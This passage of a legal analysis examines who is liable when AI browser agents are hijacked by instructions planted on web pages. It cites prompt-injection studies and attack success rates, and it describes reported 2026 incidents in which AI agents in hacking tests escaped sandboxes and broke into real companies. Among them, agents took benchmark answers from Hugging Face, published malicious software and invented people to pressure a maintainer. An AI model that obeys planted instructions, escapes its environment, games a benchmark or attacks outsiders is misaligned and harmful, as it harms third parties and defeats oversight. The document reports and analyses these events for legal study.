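Attackers already plant instructions for agents on ordinary websites. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with about 1.15 million pages that filters had flagged as suspicious, all read by a working browser agent between September 2025 and September 2026. After duplicates were removed, three AI models judged each page twice. For 58,036 pages, at least four of the six verdicts were that the page contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. Because the pool contained only flagged pages, this figure does not show how common planted instructions are on the web. It also does not show that any website lost money.

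The researchers, some of whom work at Perplexity, then tried the planted text on agents built on seven models. The original wording diverted them in only 0.49% to 4% of 1,024 tasks. But a real attacker can reword a failed attack, so the researchers had other AI models rewrite the text after each failure, for up to 64 attempts per task. The table shows the success rates for five of the seven models.

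| Model | Original text | After rewriting | After rewriting, if the attack had to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The last column matters most to websites, because it leaves out attacks that only make the agent give its user a wrong answer.

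Developers report lower rates for some newer models in their system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. In July 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, and 11 scenarios had at least one success. None succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which screen incoming pages and outgoing actions. For the older Opus 4.8, the same safeguards cut the rate from 31.5% to 0.08%.

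Part of the gap between the two sets of results comes from how the testers count. Claude Sonnet 5 is the only model in both. Anthropic reports that 0.93% of attempts against it succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 9 of the 129 scenarios, or 7%. The second figure is close to the 7.9% that Chen and colleagues found for attacks that had to change something, although the two tests differ in other ways.

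OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates that an attacker has an 8.5% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, down from 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those attacks covered coding and other tools as well as computer use, so the figure isn't specific to browsers.

Even a low hijacking rate can be harmful because many agents may read the same page. If 100,000 agents read it and 0.5% obey the attacker's instructions, the attacker controls 500 agents.

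Many of the best-known hijackings are demonstrations, such as those Brave's researchers carried out on Comet. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reported that OpenAI had found a new class of attacks on its Atlas browser through internal testing. In OpenAI's example, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

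### The attacker

The attacker is the obvious person to sue, but may never have contacted the harmed site's computers. Suppose someone posts instructions on a hobby forum and contacts no other site. An agent reads the instructions and then leaves fake reviews in an online store where its user has an account.

Section 1030(a)(5)(A) of the CFAA may still apply, because it covers intentional damage without requiring access. The attacker must have knowingly caused "the transmission of a program, information, code, or command". The planted text is information, and arguably a command. The agent made a second transmission when it followed the attacker's text and posted fake reviews.

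The store would also have to show damage. Fake reviews that distort the store's ratings impair its data, much as the false passenger details in Ryanair's case against Booking.com impaired Ryanair's data.

Sending too many messages can also count as damage. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three nearby states, let a homebuilder pursue a claim against a union over a barrage of calls and emails, some of them from members the union had urged to take part. The judges held that a transmission causes damage if it reduces the victim's ability to use its systems or data.

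An attacker might argue that they meant to advertise something, not to do damage. This defense is weak for fake reviews, because adding false data to the ratings is itself the impairment. It is stronger for a few advertisements in a comments section that leave the rest of the site's data intact.

The parts of the CFAA that require access are harder to use. An attacker could cite Smith's holding that sending instructions to an agent in the user's browser is not by itself entry. The store could reply that Smith left open cases of greater control, a description that fits a hijacker better than Perplexity.

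Prosecutors can also use 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), a general federal statute. Under it, a person who willfully causes someone else to do an act is punishable as if they had done it themselves, even if the other person is innocent.

Schwarz cites an earlier ruling in the Ryanair case that a company can be liable in a civil suit under the CFAA if it directs, induces or controls another party's violation. This theory fits Booking.com and its vendor better than it fits a hijacking, in which the user has probably violated nothing. Schwarz says Ryanair and Booking.com settled in August 2025. If so, no appeals court will review the theory in that case.

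The larger difficulty is practical, because a store may never learn who planted the text, and if it does, that person may live abroad or have no money.

### The user

The user is much easier to find than the attacker, because the spam came from the user's account. But the CFAA punishes intentional acts, and a user whose agent was reading a forum did not intend to access anything without permission or to damage a store's ratings.

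A contract claim is more plausible because a breach of contract doesn't require intent or even carelessness. Many sites' terms prohibit spam, and some, like Amazon's, make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. A store with such terms could argue that it doesn't matter who gave the agent its instructions.

The user could argue that a clause about account activity exists to stop people from sharing passwords and then disowning the purchases, and that it does not clearly require users to pay for a stranger's attack. Courts often read unclear terms against the company that wrote them. Even if the store wins, each customer probably owes only for the harm done through their own account, which could be a few dollars.

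The store might also accuse the user of negligence. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI recommends that users give agents specific instructions instead of broad access. Someone who tells an agent to handle all their messages as it sees fit, and leaves it logged in to a dozen accounts, has ignored that advice. It would be harder to blame a user for failing to notice the attack, because a hijacked agent can finish its original task and give a final answer that shows no sign of what else it did, and few people will read a long log of its actions.

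Business users are more exposed to liability than individual users. A company that runs hundreds of agents may have signed a negotiated contract with the site, has the money to pay, and can reasonably be expected to monitor what its software does.

### Why the CFAA does not cover careless design

The store would normally claim that the agent provider made an agent that was too easy to hijack. It can't bring that claim under the CFAA, because the last sentence of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(g) bars suits under that subsection for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware".

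Congress added the sentence in 2001, probably because of a lawsuit over laptops. In 1999 two laptop owners brought a class action against Toshiba and the chipmaker NEC over an alleged flaw in floppy-disk controllers that could corrupt data. Judge Heartfield, the Texas trial judge, let the CFAA claims go ahead in *Order Denying Motions for Partial Summary Judgment*. Toshiba then settled for about $2.1 billion. If selling a flawed product could violate an anti-hacking statute, almost any serious software bug might lead to a similar case.

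The bar applies only to civil suits under the CFAA, so it doesn't prevent a negligence claim under state law. It also doesn't protect a company that means to cause damage.

Careful design may not protect a cloud-hosted provider that a site has told to stay out. Section 1030(a)(5)(C) requires unauthorized access, but the site does not have to show that the provider was careless about the damage. In the Ninth Circuit, a provider whose servers keep logging in to customers' accounts after a cease-and-desist letter probably lacks authorization. If an attacker hijacks the agent during one of those visits, the site could argue that the damage resulted from the unauthorized visit, however well the agent was designed.

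This argument works best if the user sent the agent to that site. If the agent was elsewhere and the planted text redirected it there, the provider can say it never intended the visit. The provider of a local agent like Comet can also cite Smith's ruling that the user is the one who enters the site.

### Negligence toward a stranger

A site can sue a provider for negligence even if the two have no contract. It has to show that the provider owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The Comet ruling left such claims open.

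California law generally requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others, including strangers. Courts are more reluctant to make anyone protect a stranger from a third person's crime, which is how a provider would describe a hijacking. The site could reply that the provider contributed to the harm, because it released the software that the attacker exploited and, in a product like Comet, its own servers send the instructions that the agent carries out.

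The attacker's crime does not automatically excuse the provider. Many courts hold a careless person responsible for harm caused by someone else's crime if the risk of such a crime is what made their conduct careless. Two California Supreme Court cases show how much the circumstances matter. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the court held that a woman who left her car unlocked with the key in the ignition was not liable when a thief took it and hit a motorcyclist. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the court allowed a jury to hold a contractor liable for leaving a bulldozer unlocked. Young men had started it but could not stop it, and it ran downhill into a house. The court thought that a bulldozer was more likely than a car to attract meddlers, and far more dangerous in their hands.

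A hijackable agent also attracts meddlers. Anthropic has written that every web page, embedded document and advertisement is a possible route for malicious instructions, and OpenAI warned in December 2025 that such attacks were unlikely to disappear soon. A provider can hardly claim, then, that a hijacking was unforeseeable. But spam is much less dangerous than a runaway bulldozer, so a court might still find the key-in-the-car case a closer match.

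The site must then show that the provider was careless. No complete defense against prompt injection exists, so a successful attack doesn't prove carelessness. Under a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a precaution is reasonable if its burden is smaller than the harm it would probably prevent. Chen and colleagues trained a small program that screens pages for planted text at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, but it wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages when it read their HTML code. At those rates, screening a million clean pages would cost $180 and produce 13,500 false alarms, and the interruptions would matter more to a provider than the money.

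They also found that models often follow instructions that they can recognize as attacks. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed planted text, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in a separate test. A site could argue that the provider should have run a separate check before letting its agent act. The provider would point out that strong models also flagged many clean pages, more than a quarter in one case.

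Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care its makers took. Under that approach, Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 would count heavily against a company that ran the model without safeguards, because attacks succeeded hundreds of times as often without them as with them. A company that used the safeguards but whose agent was hijacked anyway would have a good defense. The site would also have to prove that the missing safeguard would have stopped the attack, which may require the provider's logs.

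### The economic loss rule

Even a careless provider may owe the site nothing. Under the economic loss rule, which is also an obstacle to claims over robots.txt, American courts generally refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. The rule exists because one careless act can cost a huge number of people money. If a driver blocks a bridge, thousands of people may lose a day's pay, and courts don't want the driver to owe all of them.

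The California Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A gas leak drove thousands of residents out of a Los Angeles neighborhood for months, and local businesses lost their customers. The court held that the businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company, because the leak had not damaged their property. A store that loses sales because of spam is in a similar position.

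The cleanup costs probably also fall under the rule, unless a court treats the spam as damage to the store's property. The store would have a better argument if hijacked agents had erased its product database. Courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance disputes, about whether data is property that someone can physically damage.

California makes an exception if the careless party was carrying out a transaction meant to benefit the person who suffered the loss. A provider's deal with its user is meant to benefit the user, and the store benefits only incidentally. The exception is easier to argue if the provider has an agreement with the store, such as one to use a channel the store opened for agents, but that agreement may determine who pays.

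Other states are more open to such claims. The closest precedents involve payment card breaches, in which hackers exploit one company's weak security and banks have to refund customers and replace their cards. In *Lone Star National Bank v. Heartland Payment Systems* (2013), the Fifth Circuit, applying New Jersey law, let banks sue a payment processor for negligence. The processor knew which banks a breach would hurt, so its potential liability was limited. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), the Seventh Circuit applied Illinois and Missouri law and rejected similar claims against a grocery chain. An agent provider would argue that even New Jersey's approach shouldn't help the store, because the provider's agents can visit almost any site and it can't know in advance which ones they might harm.

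### Product liability and the model developer

Strict product liability lets a person injured by a defective product recover damages from its maker without proving carelessness, even if they never bought it. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, but new EU rules expressly treat it as one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed.

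The answer hardly matters for a site that an agent has filled with spam, because strict product liability in the United States also excludes purely financial losses. It would matter if an agent did physical harm, for instance by switching off a warehouse's freezers through a web page.

If the model developer and the provider are different companies, the developer is harder to hold liable, because a component supplier is usually liable only if the component is defective or the supplier helped design the finished product. The provider decides which accounts the agent can use, whether it must ask before posting and which safeguards surround the model. Anthropic's tests suggest that those choices can matter more than the model. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded about eight times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5, but with safeguards the rates were nearly equal.

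A developer would face a greater risk of liability if it had told the provider that the model was safe without further protection, or had hidden test results that showed otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents built on their own models, so for those products they can't blame a separate company.

### When the planted text was on the site's own pages

If the attacker put the instructions in a product review on the store's own website, the store's failure to keep them out weakens its claims against everyone else, but it doesn't excuse the attacker.

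In a negligence case, most states reduce the damages by the plaintiff's share of the blame. If a jury set the damages at $80,000 but put 30% of the fault on the store for failing to remove the text, the provider would owe the store $56,000. Stores already filter reviews for spam, and a detector like the one Chen and colleagues built could also look for instructions to agents. As agents become common customers, a jury may expect large stores to do this.

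In a contract case, a customer could argue that the store cannot complain about a breach that its own page caused. The argument is strong if the store wrote the text that hijacked the agent. Chen and colleagues often saw "preference overrides" planted on real websites. These tell an agent to prefer something its user did not ask for, and a store or seller has an obvious motive to write them. If a stranger wrote the text, the store can say that it was a victim too.

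Users whose agents were hijacked might also want to sue the store. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually prevents people from holding a website liable as the publisher of what someone else posted there, but it would not protect a store that wrote the hijacking instructions itself. Courts have little guidance on whether Section 230 stops a provider from using a stranger's post to argue that the store was partly at fault.

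### What the provider's terms say

Providers' terms of service can't limit what a website recovers, because the website never agreed to them. They do affect how much of the loss the provider and the user each bear.

In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use offered the service "as is" and capped its liability to a user at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap was $240. The terms also excluded indirect losses, which might include money the user had to pay to a website. Such limits are common in consumer software.

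The same terms contained an indemnity clause, a promise to cover someone else's losses, which bound businesses and other organizations but not individual consumers. If a third party brought a claim arising from an organization's use of the service, the organization had to cover OpenAI's costs, including lawyers' fees. For example, if a retailer's hijacked agents flooded another store with spam and that store sued OpenAI, OpenAI could try to recover its costs from the retailer.

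An indemnity clause may not protect a provider that was careless. California courts read these clauses narrowly when a company wants someone else to pay for its own negligence, and they expect the clause to cover that negligence clearly. A large business customer can also negotiate other terms, such as making the provider pay for hijackings that its safeguards should have stopped.

### An $80,000 cleanup and $200,000 in lost sales

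Suppose an attacker plants instructions on a hobby forum, and 4,000 local agents from one provider follow them. The agents post fake reviews on a California online store's site from their users' accounts. The store spends $80,000 removing the reviews and restoring its ratings. The site stays online throughout, but shoppers no longer trust the reviews, and the store loses $200,000 in sales.

| Defendant and claim | $80,000 cleanup | $200,000 in lost sales |
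|---|---|---|
| Attacker, CFAA § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Probably recoverable | Disputed |
| Users, CFAA | $0 | $0 |
| Users, contract | At most $20 each | At most $50 each, and hard to prove |
| Users, negligence | Probably $0 | Probably $0 |
| Provider, CFAA | $0 | $0 |
| Provider, negligence | Probably $0 | Probably $0 |
| Provider or model developer, product liability | Probably $0 | Probably $0 |

The cleanup cost is the easy part of the store's claim against the attacker, because it counts as "loss" under the CFAA and $80,000 is far above the minimum. The store should record which hours and invoices relate to the fake reviews, to avoid the problems Ryanair had proving its loss.

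The lost sales are harder to recover because the definition counts lost revenue only if service was interrupted, and the store never went offline. The store could argue that the definition only determines who may sue, and that a company that meets the minimum can claim all its economic damages. In *Creative Computing v. Getloaded.com* (2004), the Ninth Circuit read "economic damages" to include money that a business loses because of a violation. A judge who prefers the narrower reading would award only $80,000. The store can't collect either award unless it finds the attacker.

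If the store sued the users, it would have to divide its losses among 4,000 people. It could seek $20 from each for the cleanup, and another $50 for lost sales if it can show that the reviews caused the loss and that customers could have foreseen it when they accepted the terms. The store is more likely to suspend their accounts until they disconnect the agent than to sue thousands of its own customers for $70 each.

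The provider is the only defendant that is both easy to find and able to pay, but the store's claims against it are weak. The agents ran in the users' browsers, the CFAA bars negligent-design claims and so rules out a claim under it over poor safeguards, and the economic loss rule probably defeats a negligence claim in California. Unless the store has insurance, it would most likely bear the whole $280,000.

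Small changes to the facts would alter this. If the flood of reviews had taken the store offline for a day, the sales it lost because of the outage would count as "loss" under the CFAA. If New Jersey law applied, the negligence claim might survive an early motion to dismiss. If the agents had been cloud-hosted and the provider had kept sending them to the store after a cease-and-desist letter, the store could seek the $80,000 from the provider under § 1030(a)(5)(C) without proving carelessness.

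## Liability when an agent breaks in without being told to

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed that their AI agents had attacked outsiders' systems during tests of hacking ability. Unlike hijackings, these cases involved no attacker who meant to cause harm, and nobody had chosen the targets. Anti-hacking statutes mostly punish people who intend to enter a computer, so lawyers disagree about whether anyone violated them.

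### The test incidents of 2026

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work and ran them without the filters that normally block it. The models got out of a restricted test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers, and took them from its production database. They also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services.

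Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and begun to contain it before speaking with OpenAI. OpenAI then helped it investigate, and said it was notifying the owners of the other services. In its first statement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. But according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. The date matters because a company that knowingly lets its agents continue an attack is in a much worse legal position.

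The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, reported three break-ins. The models' task was to find a secret hidden on a fictional network. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

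- Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It continued after its own reasoning had identified the company as real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into that company's systems.
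- An internal research model broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these break-ins happened in April. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on July 23 and notified the three organizations on July 27. Two of them had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed its own case on August 4. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no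 resulting harm. It told GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing the report, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had contacted.

AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This weakens the idea that models attack outsiders only because they mistake them for part of the exercise.

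More cases have emerged since. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organizations that agents entered their systems.

### Who "intentionally" got in

The CFAA's main access offense, § 1030(a)(2), requires intentional access without authorization. In the Hugging Face case, the access is fairly easy to attribute to OpenAI, because its systems were running the agents and no customer could count as the visitor, as Comet's users did in Amazon's case. Hugging Face had plainly not given permission, but a prosecutor has no person to point to who intended the access.

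The models' own aims can't supply the missing intent. They had a reason for picking Hugging Face, but the Ninth Circuit treats an agent as a tool, and a tool has no state of mind in law. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks that whether an agent understood it was acting on real systems may affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, but doesn't settle legal intent.

OpenAI asked its models to break into systems, but only inside the test environment. Anthropic came a little closer to ordering an attack on outsiders, because it told its model to break into another machine and set no limits on where the model could look. But Anthropic believed the model could reach only fictional machines. Someone who fires at a target on a shooting range without knowing that a person is behind it may be careless, but doesn't intend to shoot that person. Congress made a similar distinction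 in 1986, when it changed the mental state for this offense from "knowingly" to "intentionally" to exclude mistaken and careless entries.

### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a self-copying program, from a computer at MIT to expose weaknesses in network security. He designed it to limit its own copying so that nobody would notice it, but badly underestimated how fast it would spread. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centers crashed or froze. Each site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with the worm.

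The version of the CFAA at issue in *United States v. Morris* (1991) punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused at least $1,000 in losses by preventing others from using them. Morris argued that prosecutors also had to prove he intended that harm. The Second Circuit disagreed, holding that "intentionally" applied only to the access. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

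Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, regard the Morris case as a guide to rogue agents. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they stress that the worm spread and caused damage without further direction from its author. That helps a prosecutor, because it shows that a defendant needn't have picked each target. But Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers and misjudged how much harm it would do there, whereas OpenAI misjudged whether its models could get out at all.

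Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a federal court in Georgia let a car owner pursue a CFAA claim over a software update that unintentionally damaged the car. Porsche, too, meant to send the update to its customers' cars, so neither case covers a defendant who did not intend to enter a system.

*Morris* would be a much better fit for a company that releases an agent to roam the internet and break into whatever it finds, hoping only to study the results. It could also apply to a company that discovers its agents have escaped and lets the test continue.

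### What a company knows

A company can have intentions only through people. Federal law generally holds it responsible for an employee's crime if the employee was doing their job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. The simplest case against an AI developer would therefore involve an engineer who saw that agents were inside someone else's servers and kept them running to see how they would score.

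Nobody has proved that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit suing the company alleges it knew this about hundreds of agents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges more cautiously that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Which of the two happened could decide a hacking case, because employees who ignored the signs may have known about the intrusions, while employees who missed them were at most careless.

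Sometimes no single employee knows enough to show that the company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit let a jury combine what different employees knew to decide what the bank knew. That approach could help prove OpenAI's knowledge if one team knew that agents could leave the test environment and another saw strange traffic. But courts have been reluctant to use it to find an intention that no individual had.

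In Anthropic's case, Opus 4.7 identified its target as real in its recorded reasoning, so the company had that information on file before any employee read it. The law normally treats a company as knowing what its human agents learn on the job. If courts extended that rule to software, they would treat Anthropic as having known about the break-in while it was happening. They probably won't, because the rule assumes an agent with a duty to report back, whereas a log only stores information until someone reads it.

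A person can also be guilty through willful blindness. In the leading case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. A developer that switched off its agent's logs because it feared what it would find in them would probably meet this test, at least for offenses that require knowledge, but poor monitoring alone would not be enough. Willful blindness is less certain to satisfy the CFAA's requirement that access be intentional.

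### Recklessness and innocent agents

Cohen and colleagues think § 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers recklessly causing damage, could apply to a developer that disables a powerful model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks. The recklessness part of their theory is plausible, since OpenAI chose to test hacking ability without the usual filters. But the provision requires the defendant to access the computer intentionally, and only the damage can be reckless. They don't explain how a company that was reckless about both the access and the damage would meet the requirement of intentional access.

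Ryan Calo, a law professor who co-directs the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. The lab quotes him as saying a defendant would have to be "at least reckless", which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. Lawyers usually treat substantial certainty as knowledge or intent, and define recklessness as ignoring a serious risk. OpenAI's staff may well have seen a risk of escape, but there is little public evidence that they were nearly certain of one.

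The innocent-agent doctrine does not help OpenAI's accusers establish criminal intent. Under this old rule, an adult who sends a small child to steal a purse is the thief, even though the child has committed no crime. The federal version, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), can also apply to the attacker behind a hijacked agent. The doctrine attributes the child's act to the adult, but the adult must have the criminal intent. OpenAI's accusers can already say that OpenAI's tool did the act, but they still have to show that OpenAI had that intent. For secondary liability, courts likewise look for deliberate participation rather than negligence, according to a Just Security article about generative AI.

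The same problem can arise in ordinary use. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes cases where the user orders a hack, where the user gives vague instructions, and where the agent does something nobody anticipated. A fan might ask an agent for a ticket to a sold-out concert, and the agent might break into the venue's staff system to get one.

| The fan's instruction | Did the fan intend a break-in? | Likely result for the fan under § 1030(a)(2) |
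|---|---|---|
| "Break into the staff system and get me a ticket" | Yes | Guilty, with the agent as the tool |
| "Get me a ticket, whatever it takes" | Only if the fan was practically certain that the agent would break in | Usually not guilty |
| "Buy me a ticket at the listed price" | No | Not guilty |

The agent's provider didn't intend the break-in either, unless it knew the agent did this kind of thing and kept offering it. So in the last case, and often in the second, nobody has committed the offense, though a person who did the same thing would have. But a fan who learns what the agent did and sends it back for another ticket can't claim the next break-in was unintended.

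### California's law on the autonomy defense

In 2025 California enacted AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to its Civil Code and took effect on January 1, 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the operative wording.

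The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), working with the law firm Gerstein Harrow, sued OpenAI on September 29. LASST claims that OpenAI violated the CDAFA by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission, or causing that access. It cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

AB 316 probably helps LASST less than it first appears to. It bars a company from arguing that it isn't responsible because the AI did it, but a plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim, and the CDAFA provision requires the defendant to act "knowingly". If OpenAI says that none of its staff knew about the intrusion, it is denying that element, which AB 316 doesn't forbid. AB 316 also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault, so a company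 can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do.

The nonprofit, LASST, may also be the wrong plaintiff. AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the CDAFA lets the owner or lessee of a computer or data sue over damage or loss. The agents did not enter LASST's computers, so both descriptions fit Hugging Face better.

The state law doesn't change the CFAA, because a state can't rewrite the elements of a federal claim. Alston & Bird note that the state law applies to civil liability and doesn't affect federal criminal law, although they see it as part of a broader policy of keeping responsibility with the people and organizations that use AI.

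### The victims' negligence claim

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence without proving that anyone intended a break-in. A duty of care is easier to establish here than in a hijacking case because no outside criminal intervened. OpenAI's own software caused the harm while OpenAI was testing how well the software could hack.

OpenAI might say that the escape was unforeseeable, since the models had to find a previously unknown flaw to get out. Hugging Face could answer that the test was meant to measure whether models could find such flaws. *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, predicts that the next company in OpenAI's position will struggle to plead ignorance after so much publicity. Calo said that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

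Anthropic has supplied evidence that it was careless by writing that checking all internet connections before the tests and monitoring them in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to repairs made after an accident, but they may admit a company's account of what it failed to do beforehand. Anthropic could try to shift some of the blame to Irregular, and each company's share would depend partly on who had agreed to secure the test environment.

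Developers can also argue that they followed common practice. AISI described its own settings, with open internet access and filters off, as common practice in such tests. OpenAI has argued that California is suing it over a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Common practice is relevant, but it isn't a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owner of two tugboats was liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI's argument also works against it, because labs could foresee a problem that they all face.

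The harder part of a negligence claim for Hugging Face is the economic loss rule. The rule may prevent it from recovering most of what it spent on investigating and cleaning up, because that is probably a purely financial loss. The CFAA plainly covers the costs of responding to an intrusion, but Hugging Face would have to prove that the access was intentional, whereas negligence requires only carelessness.

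Lowenstein Sandler suggests that breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate claim in some of these cases. GitHub confirmed that the agents in AISI's test had broken its terms. A contract claim avoids the question of intent, but an account an agent opened without its operator's knowledge is weak evidence that the operator agreed to the terms. But an operator that let the agent act freely online would have trouble disclaiming every agreement the agent made.

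### Investigations and lawsuits

State officials reacted within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, ordered OpenAI to keep all records of the intrusion. Alabama opened an investigation and issued a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California sent its own subpoena in September, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, complains that OpenAI answered it mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

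On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of misleading people about its testing, in violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Because he did not rely on a hacking statute, he can avoid arguing that OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's computers. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was hazardous. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI could answer that ConAgra's paint was still on people's walls, whereas the attack on Hugging Face is over. Bonta's reference to more than 80 incidents may help him show a continuing danger.

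Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the harm, repay its gains, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000. They could be far higher if the court instead counted each misleading statement that reached the public, as California courts have done in other cases.

Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies under the same law. They want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups cite reports that companies were investigating thousands of incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private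 plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property themselves, but the attorney general doesn't have to meet that condition.

As of early December 2026, federal prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone, although Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Cohen and colleagues point to a June 2026 executive order directing the Justice Department to prioritize CFAA enforcement against people who use AI to break into computers. The order doesn't change what prosecutors must prove.

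Hugging Face, which has the best claim to compensation, does not appear to have sued either. OpenAI gave it access to a program that provides OpenAI's models to defenders for security work, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

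## The law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Suppose a user asks an agent in their laptop's browser to buy a box of paper. The user is signed in to the store, but the store's terms forbid AI agents, and it has told the agent's provider in writing to stay out. In California, the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Comet would probably protect the provider from a hacking claim, because the user is the one who enters the site. A British court might decide that the provider enters too, but the store could not sue under Britain's hacking statute. EU law generally doesn't treat a breach of terms as a crime, but it gives some stores a property right in their data that American law doesn't recognize.

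### Causing a computer to act

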